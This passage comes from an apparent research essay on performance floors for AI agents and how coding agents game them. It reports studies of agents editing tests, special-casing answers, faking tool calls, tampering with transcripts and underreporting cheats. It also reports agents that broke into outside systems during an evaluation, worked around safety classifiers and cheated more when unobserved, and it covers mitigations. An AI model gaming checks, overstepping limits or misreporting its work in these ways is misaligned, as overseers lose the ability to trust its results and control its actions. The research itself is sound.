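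Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. They also want developers to state their assumptions so that regulators can challenge them, as in other safety-critical industries. Regulators would then catch an obvious omission such as the port closure, though they can also overlook things. How to combine the preferences of groups that disagree about risk is still an open question in ARIA's programme, especially when those preferences are only partly known.

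An agent's learned beliefs can reduce excessive caution, because the agent can use evidence to rule out environments much faster than a committee can. But people still have to choose the agent's prior and, in Bengio and colleagues' method, the value of α. Evidence is also scarcest for rare conditions, and a capable agent might be able to influence which environments seem plausible.

It seems safer to let the agent add environments on its own but not remove any that people have required. If the additions make the floor τ infeasible, the agent can report that it has found no solution. People outside the company that built the agent can then decide whether to lower τ, drop an environment or do the job without the agent.

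## How agents meet a floor without doing what was wanted

An agent can meet the floor in ways people would reject, even when they choose the plausible set carefully. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because "pass every test" is a performance floor. Each test is an environment, the program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and τ is 1. The plausible set is a short list, so researchers can check how an agent met the floor.

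### Four ways to game a floor

An agent can satisfy the measurement without achieving the aim. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a test that required one value to equal two different strings at once. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it by wrapping the value in an object that counts as equal to any string. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, mentions language models that manipulated a labeling system to make their performance look better. It also gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things under tables.

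A worst-case rule doesn't help against this unless the plausible set includes another reading of what the designer wants, one that penalizes the trick.

An agent can also meet the floor while causing harm that the floor doesn't measure. Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. A floor on the evaluation score would have allowed this, because the score did not account for harm to outsiders. Milder cases occur in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, though in fewer than 0.01 percent of the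 completions Anthropic monitored.

Some agents behave well only in the environments where people test them. For example, a program could store the right answers to the listed tests and return nonsense for every other input. A worst-case rule is most useful against this problem because it counts rare environments as much as common ones. But it guarantees nothing outside the plausible set, and some environments are hard to test. Designers may want good behavior when nobody is watching, for instance, but they have to watch the agent to measure it.

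Finally, an agent can remove the hard environments from the test, or from its own picture of the world. Coding agents do this when they rewrite a test they can't pass. In one of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, an AI system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Other agents try to alter the evidence. Ozer and Nti report that investigators of the Hugging Face incident found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and that at least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts.

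A worst-case rule increases the incentive to dismiss a bad scenario. If the agent in the supplier example persuaded itself or its designers that the port could not close, its best guaranteed score would rise from 45 to 60 and its best expected score from 78 to about 87. If a closure had a probability of only 1 percent, dismissing it would raise the best expected score by less than 1 point but would still raise the guarantee by 15.

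### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met a legal floor for emissions performance only under test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads and published their measurements in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The company had installed software that turned the emission controls fully on only when it recognized an official test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

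Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. According to prosecutors, supervisors turned to the software after they realized they couldn't design an engine that met the new limit and would also sell well. The limit was technically achievable, since the third car in the road tests generally met it, but Volkswagen couldn't meet it along with its other requirements.

The European Union responded by adding road tests for new models in 2017. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The tests now covered more environments, but regulators had to accept a lower floor in the new ones.

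### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench to measure how often coding agents cheat. They started with 103 difficult programming-contest problems and 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, and made two impossible versions of each. The "one-off" version replaces the correct answer in one test with a wrong one. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the bug-fixing tasks, they discarded any altered test that either the real fix or the unchanged program could still pass.

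The instructions told the agent to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken the specification or the rules, so only a dishonest policy could meet the floor.

GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time on the one-off bug-fixing tasks, but only 2.9 percent of the time on the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as counting how many times a test called the program and giving a different answer the second time.

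Two studies from autumn 2026 give comparable figures for newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reused the contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 short tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome, each with four correct tests and one wrong one. The table covers tasks with a single wrong test.

| Study | Tasks | Share of tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
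| Zhong and colleagues | Bug fixes in real projects | GPT-5 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48%, o3 39% |
| Ghosh | Contest problems | Claude Sonnet 5.5 43%, Claude Opus 5.5 6%, Claude Haiku 5.5 3% |
| Ozer and Nti | Short functions | Gemini 3.6 Flash 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, Qwen3.7-Plus 69%, Kimi K3 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 0% |

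Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43 percent of one set of tasks and none of another. The faulty test may be easier to recognize in the short functions, since it is easy to check whether a phrase is a palindrome, whereas an agent working on a contest problem might doubt its own reading. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

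### Do infeasible floors cause cheating?

Ghosh also ran the original contest problems, which a correct program can generally pass. An AI judge flagged only 5 of the 202 passes. Two were attempts to install a software package. In the other three, the agent had written its code to fit an accidentally faulty test in the original benchmark, so no correct program could have met the floor in those cases either.

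But the models could solve nearly all the original problems, so they had little reason to cheat. Agents sometimes cheat when a floor is feasible but difficult, as Luo and colleagues found in their audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passes that a monitor had flagged on ordinary, solvable tasks and found that most involved cheating.

Ghosh used 55 cheats to test whether agents cheat only after honest attempts keep failing, and found that runs of failed tests did not distinguish the agents that cheated from those that didn't. The median cheat came on the agent's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 were already in the agent's first version of the program. The agents evidently read the tests, noticed the contradiction and wrote code to fit it.

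Failure seems to make agents somewhat more likely to cheat. In an exploratory analysis by Ozer and Nti, telling agents that they had failed repeatedly and been criticized raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent among the three models in the main study that cheated. Threatening them with shutdown made no difference. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on conflicting bug-fixing tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

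What counts as success matters more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code that passed it. They could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. Of the agents who saw that the tests had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

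An infeasible floor seems most likely to cause cheating when meeting it is the only result that counts as success. A separate instruction not to cheat isn't enough to prevent this.

### Permission to report failure

Ozer and Nti repeated their experiment with one more sentence in the instructions. It said that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, that the agent should leave such a test failing, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Without the added sentence, five of the models had cheated, doing so in 88 percent of their matching attempts.

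That sentence combined permission to fail with a clear order not to fit the code to the test, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Ghosh found that an order alone can prevent most cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only one when the prompt told it not to write special cases for the tests.

Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of permission to stop more directly. In their standard setup, they told agents to stop if a test was wrong but required them to complete a fixed number of turns. When they let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on solvable tasks fell slightly.

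A prompt against hacking can also increase it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports that such a prompt reduced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5 to 20 percent. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, a similar prompt also reduced that model's rate, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 24 to 31.6 percent.

In training, permission to decline has to come with a suitable reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for accepted work, r for reporting that it found no solution and nothing for failing. If designers catch cheating with probability d and subtract a penalty c when they do, an agent facing an impossible task gains more by reporting than by cheating when

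$$r > 1 - d(1+c)$$

In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught between 42 and 65 percent of the cheating on bug-fixing tasks. At a detection rate of 42 percent, with no penalty for being caught, r must exceed 0.58 to make cheating unprofitable. But an agent that must decide at the start whether to attempt a task would then decline any task it had less than a 58 percent chance of solving. With a penalty of 1, r needs to exceed only 0.16. At a detection rate of 65 percent, the same penalty makes cheating unprofitable even if an honest report earns nothing. These figures are illustrative, but they show why permission to decline works better alongside reliable detection.

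### Hidden and randomized tests

Agents can't easily write code to fit tests they can't see. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't prevent other kinds of cheating.

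Random sampling is good at exposing programs that fail often. If a program gives wrong answers on a fraction f of all inputs, its chance of passing n randomly chosen hidden tests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A program that is wrong 10 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of passing 20 tests and a 0.5 percent chance of passing 50. But a program with one special case may be wrong on just one input in a million, and it would almost certainly pass all 50. Ghosh's hidden tests caught every cheat because they included the correct answer for the input that the visible test got wrong. In ordinary use, designers wouldn't know which input to check.

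Agents may also look for the hidden material. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that when the tests were hidden, nearly every model tested tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

Telling agents that someone will check their work is easier, but less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without a notice, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when told that a person would review the work. When Ozer and Nti tried a similar notice, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95 to 43 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97 to 75 percent, but the rates of the other three models that cheated hardly changed.

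Even when a notice works, the agent may behave worse without it, just as Volkswagen's cars polluted more outside the laboratory. Ghosh tested for this by offering Sonnet a command line falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated only four times, and never through that command line. This is mildly reassuring, but four cases are too few to rule out the problem.

### Independent checks

Several measures are harder to game than one, provided they don't fail in the same way. If two monitors each miss 35 percent of cheats and their mistakes are independent, about 12 percent of cheats escape both. If they miss the same cheats because the same excuses fool them, 35 percent escape. Zhong and colleagues found that a monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's excuse that it had kept a program's outdated behavior for "backward compatibility", although the behavior contradicted the task.

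Ghosh compared an AI judge with fixed rules for detecting edited tests, copied test values and other signs of cheating. The judge detected all 55 cheats and the rules detected 27, so the rules added nothing on these cases. But the judge depends on an accurate record of the agent's actions. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's own transcript hid two actions from a simple stand-in for the judge, while a signed copy outside the agent's reach still showed them. Enforcing a floor therefore means keeping the list of environments, the scores and the evidence where the agent can't change them.

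The agent's own account is useful if someone asks for it. When Ghosh requested a final report, the agents admitted all 55 cheats. Without a request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Other models were less candid, even when a report was required. Ozer and Nti examined 467 cheats by five models. The agents recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97 percent of these cases but clearly explained it in their reports in only 30 percent. Kimi K3 explained it 84 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

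### Margins above the threshold

Designers can also ask for more than they need. If the measured score Û never exceeds the true score by more than b, then

$$\hat U(\pi,e) \ge \tau + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad U(\pi,e) \ge \tau$$

This protects against unintended measurement error, including the overestimates that selection by a threshold produces. It doesn't protect against an agent that can raise the measured score at will, because b then has no limit. "Pass every test" also leaves no room for a margin, since the required score is already the maximum.

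A margin can even encourage cheating by making the floor infeasible, as adding 6 to a floor of 40 would in the supplier example.

### Fixing one loophole at a time

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a loophole once they find it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) adds that stronger optimization keeps exposing gaps that nobody anticipated. On this view, each new test or rule removes one way to game the floor, but a more capable agent may find another.

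Training an agent to report conflicts by default would rely less on such a list. Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to reporting by default in some settings. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But when Ghosh gave it 90 contest problems, each with one wrong test, it still cheated on 5.
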